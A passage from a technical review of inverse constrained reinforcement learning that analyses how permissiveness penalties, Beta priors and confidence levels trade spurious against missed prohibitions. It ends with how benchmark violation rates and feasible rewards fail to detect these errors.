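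The network's initialization therefore builds in an assumption about unexplored places. Anwar and colleagues start from random weights, which typically put φ near 0.5. A designer could instead set the network's final bias to 4.6, so that φ starts near 0.99 and unexplored places are permitted by default. This would reduce false prohibitions in those places but might miss more real ones.

The learner also visits fewer places as training succeeds. Once it has switched to the upper bridge, no sampled run includes the harmless path to the lower one, so the penalty can counteract the spurious prohibition on that path only while the learner still takes it.

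Giving the network fewer inputs reduces the problem. Anwar and colleagues trained φ on only Ant's x and y position when learning the constraint they later transferred to a different robot, Point, because the rest of Ant's state is specific to Ant. Two demonstrations that differ in the 119 other dimensions can then count as evidence about the same place. But this only works if the designer already knows that the constraint depends on position.

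More recent methods sample a wider range of behaviour, but the restriction remains. Yang and Sibai adopt a multi-task approach, which combines several tasks with different rewards and trains a constraint to distinguish the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. Each task can lead the learner to new states, but the training signal still comes from the states visited. Zhang and colleagues observe that ICRL uses additional behaviour data to cover situations away from the expert's behaviour. The main earlier method for learning without a simulator takes this data from a fixed set of recordings, which may include violations and so can be dangerous to collect.

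Zhang and colleagues generate such runs inside a learned model instead. Their loss for the expert's data also contains a term that works against permissiveness. They write the constraint as a function c(s, a) that must not exceed zero, and they penalize the magnitude of c at the expert's state-action pairs. This pulls the boundary of the permitted region towards the expert's behaviour, whereas the permissiveness penalty would push it as far away as possible.

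### A product over a thousand steps

The trajectory form of the penalty has another weakness on long tasks. The table shows φ(τ) for the run lengths that Anwar and colleagues list, assuming φ is the same at every step.

| φ at every step | 200 steps (grid world) | 500 steps (Ant) | 1,000 steps (HalfCheetah) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² |
| 0.9 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
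| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

On HalfCheetah, a network that rates every step 99% feasible gives the whole run a value φ(τ) of 0.00004. The penalty on that run is close to its maximum, nearly the same as if the network had forbidden the run outright. This large penalty does little to correct the network because its gradient is proportional to φ(τ) and almost vanishes. With ten demonstrations and δ = 0.5, the likelihood multiplies ∇log φ(τ) for an expert run by 0.1, while the penalty multiplies it by 0.00002, about 4,600 times less.

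The effect is more extreme at the start of training, when φ is near 0.5. The standard 32-bit number format rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so a program that multiplied out the product in it would get exactly zero for all three tasks, and the penalty would have no effect on the first update. The penalty would begin to matter only after the likelihood had raised φ almost to 1 at every step of some run. On HalfCheetah, φ(τ) reaches 0.5 only when φ is about 0.9993 at a typical step.

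A penalty on individual steps avoids the problem. It adds the average of 1 − φ(s, a) over the expert's steps to the same average over the learner's steps, then multiplies the sum by δ. The penalty pulls each φ(s, a) upwards in proportion to how often the expert and the learner visit that pair, regardless of the length of the run or the value of φ at other steps. It also penalizes each forbidden step separately, so closing the whole shortcut in the warehouse incurs a larger penalty than closing the walkway. This is closer to the stated aim of choosing the fewest constraints.

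## How the weight of the penalty trades one error for the other

If we average the penalty over steps, we can calculate how δ affects a single state-action pair. The simplified model below is our own. It also averages the likelihood term over steps, gives each pair its own φ, as in a table, and holds the learner's policy fixed while φ changes.

A policy's *visitation share* at a pair is the fraction of all its steps that it spends there. Write p for the expert's share and q for the learner's. The part of the objective that depends on this pair's φ is then

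(p − q) ln φ + δ(p + q) φ

The first term comes from the likelihood and the second from the penalty. The slope of the sum is (p − q)/φ + δ(p + q). If the expert visits the pair more often than the learner does, the slope is positive and φ climbs to 1. If the learner visits it more often, the two terms pull in opposite directions and cancel at

φ₀ = (q − p) / (δ(p + q))

This point is a minimum, so training moves φ away from it, up to 1 if φ starts above φ₀ and down to 0 if it starts below. A doubtful pair therefore doesn't settle at an intermediate value, and two pairs with identical visits can end up at opposite extremes because they started on different sides of φ₀.

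When φ starts near 1, the pair stays permitted if φ₀ is below 1, which means

q/p < (1 + δ)/(1 − δ)

For a lower starting value, we replace δ in this formula by δ times that value.

| δ | Largest q/p that stays permitted, φ starting near 1 | The same, φ starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 2.64 |

Suppose a pair takes up 2% of the expert's steps and 5% of the learner's, a ratio of 2.5. Without a penalty, φ falls to 0. With δ = 0.5, the pair stays permitted if φ starts near 1, but not if it starts at 0.5. The starting value strongly affects the largest ratio at which a pair stays permitted. If φ starts at 0.5, no δ below 1 can raise that limit above 3, but if φ starts near 1, δ = 0.5 is enough to reach 3.

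The importance weights that Anwar and colleagues apply to the learner's steps slow the fall in φ, but φ still falls. For a pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, if δ = 0.5 and φ starts near 1, φ can fall only to about 0.67 within one constraint step, because the weighted terms balance there. If the learner's share is still 0.4 after the next policy step, φ can fall to about 0.29, and further rounds at that share can take it towards 0.

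### Which errors the penalty prevents

The penalty protects permitted behaviour that appears too rarely in the demonstrations, which happens by chance when there are few recordings. Suppose the expert and the learner really do visit a permitted pair at the same rate, and we expect six visits to it in the demonstrations. With δ = 0.5 and φ starting near 1, training forbids the pair if the demonstrations contain two visits or fewer. If visits occur independently, the chance of this is about 6%. With no penalty, training forbids the pair after any shortfall, which has a chance of about 45%. With δ = 0.9, it forbids the pair only if the demonstrations contain no visits to it, which has a chance of 0.25%. More data also reduces the risk. At δ = 0.5, the risk is 20% with three expected visits and 0.8% with twelve.

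The penalty also matters when the likelihood favours neither permitting nor forbidding a pair. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that when the learner's states overlap with the expert's, the likelihood produces conflicting updates, which slow training and can misclassify safe states. In the simplified model, the likelihood does not move φ when p = q, so in practice the direction φ moves depends on sampling noise. Any positive δ adds a steady push towards permitting the pair.

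Forbidden pairs that appear in the demonstrations by mistake get the same protection. Suppose the learner crosses the lion's bridge in every run, all runs have the same length, and the expert also crosses it in some demonstrations. If φ starts near 1, the network leaves the bridge open if more than a third of the demonstrations cross it at δ = 0.5, more than a quarter at δ = 0.6, and more than one in nineteen at δ = 0.9. The formula contains only p and q, so it treats a rare mistake the same way as a rare but legitimate choice. Raising δ therefore removes spurious prohibitions on rarely demonstrated pairs, but also causes the network to miss prohibitions on pairs that the expert entered by accident.

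Neither effect applies to a pair that the expert never visits. With p = 0, φ₀ is 1/δ, which is above 1 for every δ below 1, so φ falls from any starting value for as long as the learner visits the pair.

In the five-route example, a penalty of 0.3 per prohibition closed route A but left the harmless routes D and E open. The averaged penalty can't distinguish A from D and E. The expert never takes any of the three, so φ falls on each one the learner uses, whether in 40% of its runs or 5%. A learner that strictly maximizes reward would take A, then switch to B once A closed. D and E would stay open, but only because the learner never tried them. Setting δ above 1 doesn't help, since φ would then never fall on A either if it started close enough to 1.

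For undemonstrated pairs, δ changes only how fast φ falls. The slope with respect to the network's raw score is −q(1 − δφ)(1 − φ). Compared with training without a penalty, φ takes about twice as many small gradient steps to fall from 0.99 to 0.5 when δ = 0.5, and nearly eight times as many when δ = 0.9.

### Prohibitions that seal themselves

No demonstration takes the harmless path down to the lion's bridge, so φ falls along that path until the learner switches to the upper bridge. After that, p and q are both zero on the path, so both terms of the objective vanish there and the path stays wrongly forbidden for any value of δ.

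Random exploration would not reopen the path. If the learner strayed back onto it, p would still be zero, and the new samples would push φ down again. Under an averaged penalty with δ below 1, only a demonstration that uses the path can raise φ. Pairs that the expert visits can recover, because once the learner avoids one of them, p exceeds q and the likelihood alone raises φ. A mistaken prohibition therefore perpetuates itself when nobody has demonstrated the behaviour it forbids.

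A neural network can lose a prohibition it has already learned, a problem Peng and Billard call constraint forgetting. In their example, the learner runs into the left part of a rectangular obstacle in the first iteration, and the network learns to forbid that part. In the second iteration, the learner has moved elsewhere, so the new data contain nothing about the left part, and noise and approximation error can make it look permitted again. Forgetting may remove a spurious prohibition as easily as a true one, and nobody controls which kind it removes.

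Peng and Billard's remedy is a memory buffer. In each iteration, they store the lowest-scoring fraction of the states that the network classifies as forbidden and reuse those states in later training. They limit the buffer to this fraction partly to avoid learning too large a forbidden region. The buffer preserves true prohibitions, but it would also preserve spurious ones if it stored harmless states.

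A poorly trained policy may visit harmless states that the network then learns to prohibit unnecessarily, making the next policy worse. Peng and Billard therefore also discard a learner's run unless its return exceeds that of the demonstration from the same starting point by a set margin. This can prevent some of the spurious prohibitions that δ can only delay.

The designer can deliberately reopen a sealed pair by asking the expert for another demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates these requests by choosing start and goal states whose demonstrations should reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the bridge example, asking the expert to start halfway down the harmless path would give that path a positive p.

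### Sums, averages and the number of demonstrations

These results change if the code sums the penalty over trajectories while averaging the likelihood, as the published formula does. The update can then permit a run that the expert never makes. With M learner runs, this happens once

φ(τ) > 1/(Mδ)

At δ = 0.5, this threshold falls from 0.2 for 10 runs to 0.04 for 50 and 0.01 for 200. Collecting more learner runs to reduce noise in the gradient therefore also makes the method more permissive, even if δ stays the same. If φ(τ) starts near 1 and Mδ is well above 1, the network never forbids any run, including those that cross the lion's bridge.

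On long tasks, φ(τ) stays close to zero until φ is almost 1 at every step, so the reversal may come late or not at all. Dividing the sum by the number of runs at least makes δ comparable across batches of different sizes.

An averaged penalty has a different drawback: its influence doesn't fade as demonstrations accumulate. In Bayesian inference, the log-likelihood is summed over demonstrations while the prior enters once, so with ten times as much data, the prior counts for a tenth as much relative to the evidence. If we average both the likelihood and the penalty, their relative weight stays the same. At δ = 0.5, for example, the limit on q/p is 3 for any number of demonstrations.

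The penalty in the five-route example has the same property, because it applies per demonstration. Suppose D is forbidden as well as A, and 100 demonstrations avoid both. With A closed and D open, the chance that all 100 would avoid D is about one in 80 million. But forbidding D raises the log-likelihood by only 0.182 nats per demonstration, so a learner with a penalty of 0.3 leaves it open.

To make the penalty fade with more data, as a prior's influence does, the designer could divide δ by the number of demonstrations. A weight of 0.5 at ten demonstrations would become 0.05 at 100, and the limit on q/p would drop from 3 to about 1.1. This isn't clearly an improvement, because more data removes chance gaps in the demonstrations but doesn't correct a learner that behaves differently from the expert for reasons unrelated to the constraint. With a limit of 1.1, φ would fall in a permitted corridor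 that the learner uses 15% more often than the expert. A constant δ of 0.5 would keep the limit at 3 and allow for this kind of mismatch.

Published descriptions differ on these points. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the 2021 penalty as an expectation, E[1 − φ(τ)]. Their own method replaces it with a prior. In theory, the prior's influence should shrink as demonstrations are added, because the prior enters the objective once while the likelihood sums over the demonstrations. But they approximate the prior term by a sum over the state-action pairs in the dataset, so it grows with the data too.

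The survey by Liu and colleagues also writes the penalty as an expectation, but leaves out δ and adds the penalty to an objective that training maximizes. The plus sign looks like a misprint, since implementing it literally would reward the network for forbidding things.

### Published weights and sweeps

With an averaged per-step penalty, the weights that Anwar and colleagues used (0.5 for the grid world and HalfCheetah, 0.6 for Ant) would correspond to limits of 3 and 4 if φ started near 1, or 1.67 and 1.86 if it started at 0.5. The published penalty applies to whole trajectories, so these limits describe only the simplified model, not the original experiments.

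The paper doesn't explain how the weights were chosen. It mentions hyperparameter sweeps run with a software tool but reports no results from them. The ablations, all on HalfCheetah with five random seeds, switch importance sampling and early stopping on and off and vary the number of network updates per policy step, but they keep δ at 0.5 throughout.

A short literature search found no published sweep of δ. The closest result is from Zhang and colleagues, who compare weights of 0.1 and 0 for the term that pulls their constraint's boundary towards the expert's data. On all five tasks, removing that term from a reduced version of their method raised the share of recorded transitions that the constraint allows. On one task, the share rose from 0.088 to 0.445. Two settings are too few to show how the share varies with the weight, and Zhang and colleagues list the need for environment-dependent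 loss weights as a limitation of their method.

Studies of imitation learning have varied a related weight, which regularizes a learned reward instead of a constraint. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) tests weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. Performance stays strong from 0.1 to 1 but degrades at 2, where the regularizer begins to dominate reward training. *RIZE* (2025) similarly reports that large weights constrain the learned rewards too tightly and limit learning, while smaller ones favour expert-like behaviour.

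These results make it plausible that a wide range of δ values would work, but we can't use them to locate that range. The weights multiply different quantities, and the co-pretraining experiments measure only the return. A constraint learner could get a good return while breaking the true constraint, so the return could stay flat as δ varies even if the number of missed prohibitions changes a lot.

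### Other settings that shift the balance

The decision threshold comes closest to doing the same job as δ. Peng and Billard train a classifier to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's. With equal weight on the two datasets, the best possible classifier outputs p/(p + q). They permit a state if the output exceeds 0.5f, where f is the fraction of permitted states in the combined data that come from demonstrations. Rearranging this condition gives

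q/p < (2 − f)/f

If we set f = 1 − δ, this is the rule we derived for φ starting near 1. A penalty weight of 0.5 corresponds to a threshold of 0.25, and a weight of 0.9 to a threshold of 0.05. The equivalence is our own calculation and depends on the simplified model, but it suggests a quick experiment. A designer can change the threshold without retraining the classifier and see which states switch between allowed and forbidden. The policy does need retraining, because it would visit different states under different prohibitions.

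A larger cost budget can make the policy less strict but the learned constraint stricter. Any positive budget lets the learner send some runs across a bridge that the network completely forbids, so the policy is more permissive than the network. Those runs also keep q above zero on the bridge and the path leading to it, so φ continues to fall on both. The multi-task formulation that Yang and Sibai adopt has a similar setting, a cost threshold that the user chooses.

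Network size affects which state-action pairs are classified together. Anwar and colleagues use one hidden layer of 20 units for the grid world and HalfCheetah, and two layers of 40 for Ant. Zhang and colleagues use two layers of 256. A small network can only draw a simple boundary, so it may be unable to forbid one pair without also affecting nearby pairs. Expert visits nearby may then cause the network to permit a pair it had forbidden, or learner visits nearby may cause it to forbid one it had permitted. We can't predict from the size alone which error will grow, so a δ tuned for one network may not suit another.

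Early stopping can distinguish A from D, which an averaged penalty can't. The push on an undemonstrated pair is proportional to q, so if the learner uses A in 40% of its runs and D in 10%, φ initially falls four times as fast on A. If training stops soon enough, A is forbidden and D is still allowed. Stopping early only delays the constraint on D, because φ continues to fall there in the next iteration if the learner still uses D. Anwar and colleagues train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each gradient, so the actual speeds would not follow these proportions exactly.

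### Choosing δ without the true constraint

In a real application, nobody can count spurious and missed prohibitions, because the true constraint is unknown. One way to choose δ is to start from a guess about the learner. Peng and Billard assume that the expert and the learner distribute their visits similarly over the permitted states. If a fraction g of the learner's steps are permitted, and both datasets have equal weight, then f = 1/(1 + g), and the equivalent penalty weight is

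δ = g/(1 + g)

If 90% of the learner's steps are permitted (g = 0.9), δ should be about 0.47, and if half are, about 0.33. It never exceeds 0.5, because the rule treats the two errors as equally bad. If missing a prohibition is four times as bad as adding a spurious one, we should permit a state only when it is more than 80% likely to be permitted. With g = 0.9, δ then drops to about 0.16.

Peng and Billard suggest estimating f from the data as the classifier's highest output on any demonstrated state. This works poorly when the expert takes a detour. In the bridge example, the learner at first never uses the upper bridge, so an accurate classifier outputs 1 there. This gives f = 1, or δ = 0, which removes the penalty. The assumption of similar visits therefore fails when the expert's detour provides evidence of a constraint. In their experiments, Peng and Billard treat f as a parameter to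 tune.

A second approach is to train with several values of δ and check each result using evidence that can be gathered without knowing the true constraint. Demonstrations held out of training can reveal spurious prohibitions, since any prohibition that a clean demonstration breaks must be wrong. If 2% of the expert's demonstrations break a spurious prohibition, 50 held-out demonstrations have a 64% chance of revealing it, and 150 have a 95% chance. Demonstrations with new starting points or goals are more useful, because repeats of the same task rarely enter places the training data missed.

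Held-out demonstrations can't reveal missed prohibitions, but comparing returns in the nominal environment sometimes can. If the trained learner still earns clearly more than the expert, it is probably doing something the expert avoids. A reasonable rule is to take the largest δ at which the learner no longer beats the expert by more than a set margin, and check that setting on the held-out runs. The comparison fails if the expert is just slow, because a better learner would then appear to violate a prohibition. It also can't detect a missed prohibition when violating it offers no extra reward.

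Some prohibitions look spurious but are not caused by the choice of δ. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. For example, a car may still be on the road but moving too fast to stop before a cliff. Raising δ until the network permits such states would be a mistake. But which states these are depends on the vehicle, so a constraint learned from a car with weak brakes may forbid states that are safe for a car with better ones.

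An algorithm could also adjust δ automatically. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a fixed regularization weight acts as a fixed Lagrange multiplier. It replaces the usual sweep over weights with a limit on worst-case performance and a weight that rises while the policy is not robust enough and falls as robustness improves. Constraint learning could limit the network to forbidding at most 1% of held-out expert steps, with δ rising when it forbids more and falling when it forbids less. The designer would still have to choose the percentage, but it is easier to judge than δ. The weight would also need a cap below 1, and no value under that cap could reopen a path that neither the expert nor the learner uses.

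## Priors and confidence levels in place of a fixed penalty

The penalty weight δ is hard to choose partly because it has no everyday meaning. A Bayesian prior is easier to interpret because it is the probability that a route is permitted, assigned before any demonstrations are seen. Bayes' rule then determines how much the demonstrations should change that probability.

In the five-route example, the expert made ten runs and used only B and C, so those two must be permitted. Eight candidate constraints remain, one for each combination of A, D and E, and the likelihood of each is proportional to 1/Z¹⁰. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives the probability that each route is forbidden:

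| Prior chance that a route is permitted | A forbidden | D forbidden | E forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 88% | 74% |
| 90% | 96% | 41% | 22% |

If the learner closes every route that is more likely forbidden than not, it wrongly closes D and E under the 50% prior, but closes only A under the 90% prior. The prior matters less with more data. After 100 runs that all use B or C, both priors give D and E a probability above 99.9% of being forbidden.

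The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method of this kind, published by Papadimitriou and colleagues in 2023. The method samples candidate sets of forbidden states, starting from an uninformative prior. If "uninformative" means that every set is equally likely, each state starts with a 50% chance of being forbidden, as in the top row of the table, so the prior does not favour the least restrictive constraint. Sampling whole sets also becomes intractable in continuous spaces.

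### A distribution for each state-action pair

Liu and colleagues proposed variational ICRL, alongside their benchmark, to bring the Bayesian approach to continuous spaces. For each state-action pair, the network produces two raw numbers, f₁ and f₂, and a smooth function makes them positive:

u = ln(1 + exp(f₁)), v = ln(1 + exp(f₂))

The numbers u and v are the parameters of a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values of φ between 0 and 1. (The paper calls them α and β, but those letters already have other meanings here.) The mean is u/(u + v), and a larger total u + v concentrates the distribution more tightly around the mean. For example, Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03.

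Nobody can compute the exact posterior distribution in a large space, so training looks for a close approximation by maximizing

E[log P(demonstrations | φ)] − Σ KL(Beta(u, v) ‖ Beta(u₀, v₀))

The expectation is over values of φ drawn from the network's distributions. Beta(u₀, v₀) is the prior, and the sum covers the state-action pairs in the data. Each divergence has an exact formula:

KL = ln[Γ(u + v)/Γ(u₀ + v₀)] + ln[Γ(u₀)Γ(v₀)/(Γ(u)Γ(v))] + (u − u₀)[ψ(u) − ψ(u + v)] + (v − v₀)[ψ(v) − ψ(u + v)]

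Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of Γ. The divergence applies to single pairs, so it still has an effect on long tasks, where the 2021 trajectory penalty almost vanishes.

### The prior's mean and its total count

The prior's mean sets how permissive it is, and its total count sets the penalty for departing from it. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(0.9, 0.1) both have a mean of 0.9, but the divergence from the uniform distribution Beta(1, 1) to Beta(9, 1) is 8 − ln 9, or 5.80 nats, while the divergence to Beta(0.9, 0.1) is ln 10.17 − 1, or 1.32 nats.

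| Network's distribution for a pair | Divergence from prior Beta(9, 1) | Divergence from prior Beta(0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1), probably permitted | 0 | 1.07 |
| Beta(1, 1), undecided | 5.80 | 1.32 |
| Beta(1, 9), probably forbidden | 21.74 | 3.24 |

The difference between the bottom and top rows is the penalty for forbidding a pair rather than permitting it with equal certainty. It is 21.74 nats under Beta(9, 1) and 2.17 under Beta(0.9, 0.1). The penalty is proportional to u₀ − v₀, so multiplying the count by ten at the same mean also multiplies the penalty by ten. A uniform prior has u₀ = v₀, so its penalty is zero.

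Liu and colleagues say that their divergence extends the 2021 penalty by also regularizing the variance of the constraint, and the formula supports this. Beta(0.9, 0.1), Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) have the same mean, so a per-step penalty on 1 − φ is the same for all three. Their divergences from a Beta(9, 1) prior are 5.79, 0 and 0.77 nats, so the divergence penalizes the network for being either less or more certain than the prior.

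The variance affects behaviour because the learner has to satisfy all the sampled constraints. Liu and colleagues credit this requirement for their method's conservative policies. A draw from Beta(9, 1) falls below 0.5 about 0.2% of the time, and a draw from Beta(0.9, 0.1) about 8% of the time. Over ten steps with independent draws, the chance of at least one value below 0.5 is 2% for Beta(9, 1) and 55% for Beta(0.9, 0.1). A low count makes the prior easier to overrule, but it can also make the policy more cautious wherever the network's distribution stays close to the prior.

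The paper does not give u₀ and v₀ for any of its environments. Its appendix lists batch sizes, layer sizes and random seeds, and refers readers to the released code for the rest. Anyone reproducing a result needs both numbers, because the mean alone doesn't determine the penalty for a prohibition.

### When the prior counts once per data point

Liu and colleagues add the divergence for every state-action pair in the data because this makes gradients easy to compute on small batches. As a result, the influence of their prior doesn't shrink as more data arrive. We can work out the effect in the simplified model used for δ, assuming equal numbers of expert and learner runs.

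Suppose the expert visits a pair n times in total and the learner visits it m times. If the prior counts once per pair, the best distribution is

Beta(u₀ + n − m, v₀)

The prior then has the same effect as adding imaginary expert visits to the data. Under Beta(9, 1), eight learner crossings of the lion's bridge lower the mean to 0.5, and a ninth sets φ to 0. Under Beta(0.9, 0.1), one crossing is enough to set φ to 0.

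If the divergence counts once for every visit by the expert or the learner, the best distribution is instead

Beta(u₀ + (n − m)/(n + m), v₀)

The fraction is always between −1 and 1, so the data can shift u by at most 1, however many runs there are. The table shows the resulting mean of φ.

| Prior | Equal visits | Learner visits 3 times as often | Learner visits 9 times as often | Only the learner visits |
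|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

Under Beta(9, 1), φ for the lion's bridge would stay at 0.89 after ten crossings or ten thousand. Under Beta(0.9, 0.1), φ falls to 0 once the learner's visits outnumber the expert's by more than 19 to 1. A penalty weight of 0.9 gives the same limit when φ starts near 1, but with this prior the starting value makes no difference because the objective has only one maximum.

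More data doesn't narrow these distributions either. With six expert visits and four learner visits, u rises by 0.2, and it rises by the same amount with 60 and 40. Liu and colleagues want the distribution to capture the uncertainty that comes from limited demonstrations, but in this model a small dataset and a large one with the same proportions produce the same distribution.

Two details of the code could change these results. The first is the weight w on the divergence, which changes the largest possible shift in u from 1 to 1/w, so a weight of 0.1 would let the data outweigh Beta(9, 1). The second is which data the sum covers, which is unclear from the paper. If it covers only the demonstrations, no divergence applies to the lion's bridge, and φ falls to 0 there under any prior. Liu and colleagues judged that this regularization had limited impact in their grid-world tests.

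### Sparsity without a prior

The survey by Liu and colleagues also suggests standard sparsity regularizers such as the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the costs. A natural way to write the objective is

maximize L − η Σ |c(s, a)|

where L is the log-likelihood and η sets the strength. If c = 1 − φ and φ is always 0 or 1, the sum is the number of forbidden pairs. In a continuous space, an integral replaces the sum and measures their volume.

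A program has to estimate that integral from samples. If the samples come from expert and learner runs, we get the averaged penalty again, which covers only visited behaviour. Samples spread evenly over the whole space would measure volume and also reach places that nobody visits any more. The penalty would then gradually undo the spurious prohibition on the harmless path to the lion's bridge. But it would also undo the true prohibition on the bridge, since neither the expert nor the learner goes there once the learner has switched routes. The learner would then have to rediscover the violation.

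The survey also mentions −log φ as a possible cost. With expert and learner samples, the part of the objective that depends on one pair then becomes

[(1 + η)p − (1 − η)q] ln φ

For η below 1, φ rises if q/p is below (1 + η)/(1 − η) and falls if q/p is above it. We found the same limit for δ when φ started near 1, but here it applies from any starting value. This change to the cost would therefore remove the dependence on initialization for any pair that the expert or the learner visits.

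The survey treats bounded rationality, the assumption that experts sometimes take less rewarding actions, as indirect regularization. It enters the policy step through the entropy bonus H(π)/β and changes how much evidence for a constraint each absence from the demonstrations provides. No term measures the size of the constraint, so bounded rationality implements none of the four meanings of "least".

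In the five-route example, we can vary β while keeping the rewards fixed. The table gives the gain from each prohibition, in nats per demonstration, as we close A, then D, then E.

| Assumed β | Forbid A | Then forbid D | Then forbid E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 0.354 | 0.239 | 0.212 |
| Original | 0.511 | 0.182 | 0.105 |
| Twice the original | 0.872 | 0.091 | 0.024 |

A more rational expert would rarely use D or E anyway, so their absence is weaker evidence of a prohibition. With a penalty of 0.2 nats per prohibition, the learner prohibits all three routes at half the original β and only A in the other two cases. Every gain is still positive, so bounded rationality can make a penalty easier to set but can't replace it.

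Offline methods have to learn from a fixed set of recordings, with no simulator. The survey describes one by Quan and colleagues (2024), whose policy objective is

maximize E_ρ[r(s, a)] − κ D(ρ ‖ ρ_O)

Here ρ is the policy's distribution over state-action pairs, ρ_O is the distribution in the recordings, D measures how far apart they are, and κ is a weight. The policy must be consistent with the environment's transitions and give no probability to forbidden pairs. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, this one searches for policies that earn more reward than the expert. For each such policy, it then assigns a positive cost to at least one pair that the policy uses and the expert does not.

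If we read "at least one" as "as few as possible", this implements the count of forbidden pairs. But in the warehouse example, a cost on any of the four places would work equally well, and the objective in the survey has no term for choosing between them. The divergence regularizes the policy, not the constraint. Too large a κ could cause missed prohibitions, because the search would stay close to the recordings and might never find a high-reward shortcut that the expert avoids.

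### A constraint at least as strict as the true one

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lets the user choose a confidence level λ and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ. Its example is a car changing lanes, where φ(τ) is the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre τ safe.

A network compares a candidate trajectory with each demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which serve as fractional counts of evidence that the trajectory is feasible or infeasible. These counts determine a Beta distribution over φ(τ). The method takes the 1 − λ quantile of this distribution as φ*(τ), so the true φ(τ) is at least that high with probability λ. φ*(τ) replaces φ(τ) in the training objective.

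Suppose every demonstration counts fully as evidence that a trajectory is feasible. Ten demonstrations then give Beta(11, 1), and 100 give Beta(101, 1).

| Confidence level λ | φ* with 10 demonstrations | φ* with 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.993 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.977 |
| 99% | 0.66 | 0.955 |

Requiring a higher confidence level makes the constraint stricter, and more demonstrations relax it. The definition takes the highest φ* that meets the confidence level, so the method still favours a permissive constraint, but only among those strict enough to meet that level. The permissiveness penalty, by contrast, favours permission even when there is little evidence that a behaviour is safe.

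The paper uses the same idea to decide when to stop collecting data. The user specifies how much reward the final policy must earn. If the policy falls short at the chosen confidence level, the user gathers more demonstrations and infers a looser constraint, and repeats this until the policy earns enough.

The stated confidence depends on the network's distributions being accurate, and the training objective doesn't measure this. It raises φ* on expert trajectories and lowers it on learner trajectories, whether or not values given with 90% confidence are strict enough 90% of the time. The quantile also applies to each trajectory separately. If 20 trajectories each have a 90% chance of a strict enough value and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 values are strict enough is only 12%. A designer should therefore test the confidence level in environments where the true constraint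 is known.

The algorithm listing also probably contains a misprint. It requires the expected φ* to stay below a small budget, which would push the learner toward infeasible trajectories. The budget should apply to 1 − φ*.

These neural methods date from 2022 to 2024. A brief literature search found no neural constraint prior from 2025 or 2026, but it was too limited to rule one out. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) and needs no examples of violations. It describes its method as the first framework for actively inferring constraints over continuous state spaces. Zhang and colleagues use a neural constraint but regularize it with weighted loss terms.

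### Choosing which way to lean

A strict constraint makes sense when one violation could do irreversible harm, the agent can safely stop or ask for help, and the expert can provide more demonstrations. An agent that might meet the lion should not treat an unfamiliar bridge as safe just because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. A permissive constraint is better when violations do little harm or another safeguard will catch them, and when refusing to act would defeat the purpose of the task. It also suits someone who wants to know which prohibitions the demonstrations support.

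The strictest approach forbids everything the demonstrations don't cover. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a version by Lindner and colleagues (2024), which permits only policies whose average features are a weighted mixture of the demonstrated policies' average features. This method works without knowledge of the expert's reward, but Liu and colleagues warn that the learner may perform very poorly on new tasks.

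A stricter rule can also create new dangers. While designing their highway benchmark, Liu and colleagues tried requiring a gap of 60 m between cars, in line with the usual two-second recommendation. They gave the learner the rule instead of having it infer one, and it learned to keep the distance by frequently driving off the road.

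## Benchmarks that judge the learned constraint by the policy it produces

Most researchers in this field evaluate a learned constraint by training a policy under it and watching how that policy behaves in an environment where they know the true constraint, rather than by inspecting the learned constraint itself. They usually report the *violation rate*, which is how often the policy breaks the true constraint, and the *feasible reward*, which is the reward the policy collects before its first violation.

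Papers count violations differently. Anwar and colleagues report the average number of violations per time step. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues counts a whole run as a violation if any step breaks the constraint, as does *ILCL* (2025), which learns logical rules about how a task unfolds over time. Zhang and colleagues count the violating steps in a 1,000-step run. If a robot breaks the constraint only in the last ten steps of every 1,000-step run, the first method gives a violation rate of 1%, the second gives 100%, and the third gives a count of 10.

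### What the scores can detect

A missed prohibition raises the violation rate only if the reward leads the policy to the forbidden place, and a spurious prohibition lowers the reward only if it blocks a route better than any still allowed. The table applies this to the five-route example, assuming the policy always takes the best route the learned constraint allows. Only A is truly forbidden, and the three best routes are A, B and C, in that order.

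| Routes the learned constraint forbids | Errors | Violation rate | Feasible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0% | Full value of B |
| A, D, E | D and E are spurious | 0% | Full value of B |
| A, B | B is spurious | 0% | Full value of C |
| None | A is missed | 100% | Whatever the agent earns before the danger on A |
| D, E | A is missed, D and E are spurious | 100% | Whatever the agent earns before the danger on A |
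| All five | B, C, D and E are spurious | 0% | None |

A perfect constraint and one with two spurious prohibitions get identical scores. The policy in the bottom row does nothing, so it breaks no rules and its violation rate is zero. A low violation rate is therefore a good result only if the reward is also high.

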